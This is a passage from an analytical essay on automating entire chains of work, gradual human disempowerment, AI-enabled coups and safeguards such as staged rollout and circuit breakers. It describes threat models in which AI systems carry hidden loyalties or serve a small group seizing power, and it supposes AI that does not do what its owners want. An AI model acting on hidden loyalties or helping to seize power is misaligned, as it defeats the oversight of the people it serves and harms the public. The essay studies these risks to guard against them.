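Jones adds that weak links may speed up the harms of AI even as they slow its benefits. In the economy of 20 equally important tasks described earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5, raising one task's output tenfold increases total output by about 5%, while cutting one task's output by 90% reduces the total by 31%. If tasks could freely replace one another, the same cut would reduce the total by only 4.5%. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker needs to succeed at only one link, whereas growth requires progress at nearly all of them.

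Automating every link does not remove this danger, and using the same software for all of them can add another. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the faults in AI-written code. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, independently of the first, only 1% of the faults get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it will tend to miss the same faults, and nearly 10% will still get through. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

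In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how widely a failure in one shared component can spread. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many could not restart, so staff had to go to them and repair them by hand. How quickly organisations recovered depended on the staff they still had, and an organisation with nobody who understood the machines would have waited longer.

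People can also refuse orders that a machine doing their job might follow. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI did their work. The paper identifies three risks. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal to themselves, developers could hide a secret loyalty in systems that others use, and a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable models. Its proposed safeguards include rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

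This argument is a forecast, since no coup of this kind has happened. Armed forces buy equipment slowly, and several competing companies build the leading models, so an aspiring dictator would need either physical force that machines cannot yet supply or the help of people who could still refuse. Soldiers stage coups as well as prevent them, so an army of machines that reliably obeyed the constitution could make a coup harder. Much therefore depends on who can change the machines' instructions and whether anyone else would notice.

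### Production webs and gradual disempowerment

Whole-chain automation could also remove people's influence without anyone planning it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) imagines a "production web" in which companies first use AI to help managers, then to replace them. The most automated companies find it fastest to trade with one another. Their shareholders get rich, so few people with influence want to stop them, and their operations become too complex to regulate. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

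Human partners matter because each company is a step in another company's chain. Suppose an order passes through six firms and software at each one takes an hour, so the order takes six hours. If one firm waits a day for a manager's approval, the order takes 30 hours. The other five firms then have a reason to replace that supplier, which puts pressure on the manager from outside their own company.

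Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that the story seems to need AI systems that don't do what their owners want. If every owner had a faithful and capable assistant, the assistants would warn of the danger, and the owners could bargain to avoid it. Critch thinks the competitive process would produce the outcome whichever companies took part. Climate change supports Critch to some extent, since governments have known about a shared danger without agreeing quickly on a remedy.

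Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without them. Wages make up around 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so most production is by people and for people. If machines replaced their labour, people would lose the income that gives them influence as customers and the leverage of being able to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. On this account, a human bottleneck that slows the economy also protects the people in it. The East Coast dockworkers, for example, won large raises because ports still need them.

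Oil is the nearest historical comparison, because it also lets a state raise money without much labour from its citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. The comparison gives the argument of Kulveit and colleagues modest support at most, and suggests that a country's prior institutions matter.

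Several critics accept the concern but dispute how events would unfold. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that nearly every feedback in these scenarios makes the problem worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. He expects conflict, counter-movements and different paths in different countries, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the argument for concern assumes today's institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, so anyone who doubts this has to reconsider its conclusions.

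Others reply that people could live on shares in the automated economy or on taxes that states raise from AI. Either could provide income, but an index fund holds only listed companies, so it would miss gains that stay in private ones, and the taxes would last only if they withstood lobbying by the companies that pay them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes another common response, that of leaving the problem to future AI systems that have people's interests at heart. Those systems would still have owners who face competition.

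According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully automated firms. If these teams outperform unaided people while their human members' values affect the work less and less, people could lose influence while everybody still has a job, and employment figures would not show the loss.

### Reasons the jump may not come, or may do good

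Firms may never want to automate the whole chain. Partial automation is often cheaper, because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. Li and colleagues found this especially true of complex tasks with many subtasks, where the cheapest arrangement left much of the work to people. Customers may also prefer a person. Jones points out that a phone can now beat the world's best chess player, yet chess is more popular than ever, because people like watching other people play. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people would always play a substantial part in automated systems, partly because some products are worth too little to justify automating every mode of operation, and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without people involved.

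Institutions also slow the jump. Dockworkers' contracts keep fully automated terminals out of East Coast ports until 2030, and regulators can ground a whole fleet in a day. A firm that cannot insure an unsupervised system may have to keep a supervisor. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Voters can also object. Castro cites a 2026 poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. However, people who oppose a data centre nearby do not necessarily oppose the services it provides.

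Another objection is that some human steps are not worth protecting. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He warned that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable.

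A weak review can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A careful reviewer who catches 60 and wrongly overturns 20 good decisions leaves 60 mistakes. A hurried reviewer who catches 10 and wrongly overturns 30 leaves 120, which is 20 more than with no reviewer. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

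People also die because of delay. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long run in the futures they explored, and hundreds of thousands more in some. If cars with half the risk drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 2,000 of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year.

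This is a strong argument for automating driving where the machines are safer, but a much weaker one for removing everyone else, because the lives saved come from replacing the driver. The speed lost by keeping officials who can suspend a service and crews who help stranded cars is small compared with the safety lost by keeping human drivers. The RAND comparison also assumes that the public tolerates early crashes, and a serious crash could delay the technology longer than caution would have.

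### What could reduce the pressure or the harm

Standard interfaces between steps reduce the advantage of automating them together. In the three-step workflow described earlier, chaining all the steps saves about 20 minutes, largely because the first step takes about 25 minutes on its own, with or without AI. If a standard format cut a round of AI work and checking on that step to 10 minutes, chaining would save only 5, and keeping a human check in the middle would add little time. Shipping containers are good evidence that standards let people change one step without rebuilding the steps next to it. But standard interfaces also make a person as easy to replace as a machine, so the human step isn't secure even when there is less need to automate the whole chain at once.

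Staged rollout limits how many people a mistake can reach. CrowdStrike sent its update to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. Utah's prescription pilot also begins with a doctor approving every renewal. Stages are much less effective against rare failures than frequent ones, because a trial needs about 30,000 cases without harm to establish with confidence that the true rate of harm is below one in 10,000. Some failures also appear only at scale, as Waymo's backlog of requests did during the San Francisco power outage.

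OpenAI has proposed something similar for the most capable AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes safeguards that laboratories would have to put in place before each increase in capability. If only one laboratory stopped to do this, it would face the competitive disadvantage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the proposal depends on the laboratories agreeing. No such agreement has yet been tested, and deciding when a safeguard is good enough would take human time.

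Reversible automation means keeping the skills, equipment and records that would let people take a task back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why this matters beyond any one firm. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. A society that could still run its power stations by hand would have a way to restore its influence.

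There is some evidence that institutions can recover a lost skill while somebody still has it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and could help. But keeping people in practice on live work slows that work down. If a machine is 100 times faster than a person, leaving 5% of the work to people cuts the overall speedup to about 17 times, and leaving 1% cuts it to about 50 times. Simulators avoid most of this slowdown, and Bainbridge recommended them where hands-on work was impractical. She also noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Simulators can teach general strategies, but people need the real system to learn how it behaves in unusual conditions.

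A person can effectively check an automated system only with the authority to stop it, enough information to know when to do so, and enough time to decide. Toyota has long allowed workers on its assembly lines to pull a cord that summons help and stops the line if the problem continues. The company accepts the lost minutes because a defect costs more to fix later. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds has formal authority but too little time to use it. Bainbridge advised that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. A system slowed in this way would be vulnerable to a rival without the same limit, so it would probably need a regulator or an industry rule to survive.

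When events move too fast for people to follow, a machine can stop the process and a person can decide whether to restart it. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped send American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. A rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Regulators later added automatic pauses for individual shares. Aurora used a slower version of this arrangement at its Palmer terminal, where a person approved each relaunch. The arrangement works only where stopping is safe, so on freeways a person's power to halt driverless cars isn't very useful until engineers give the cars somewhere safe to stop.
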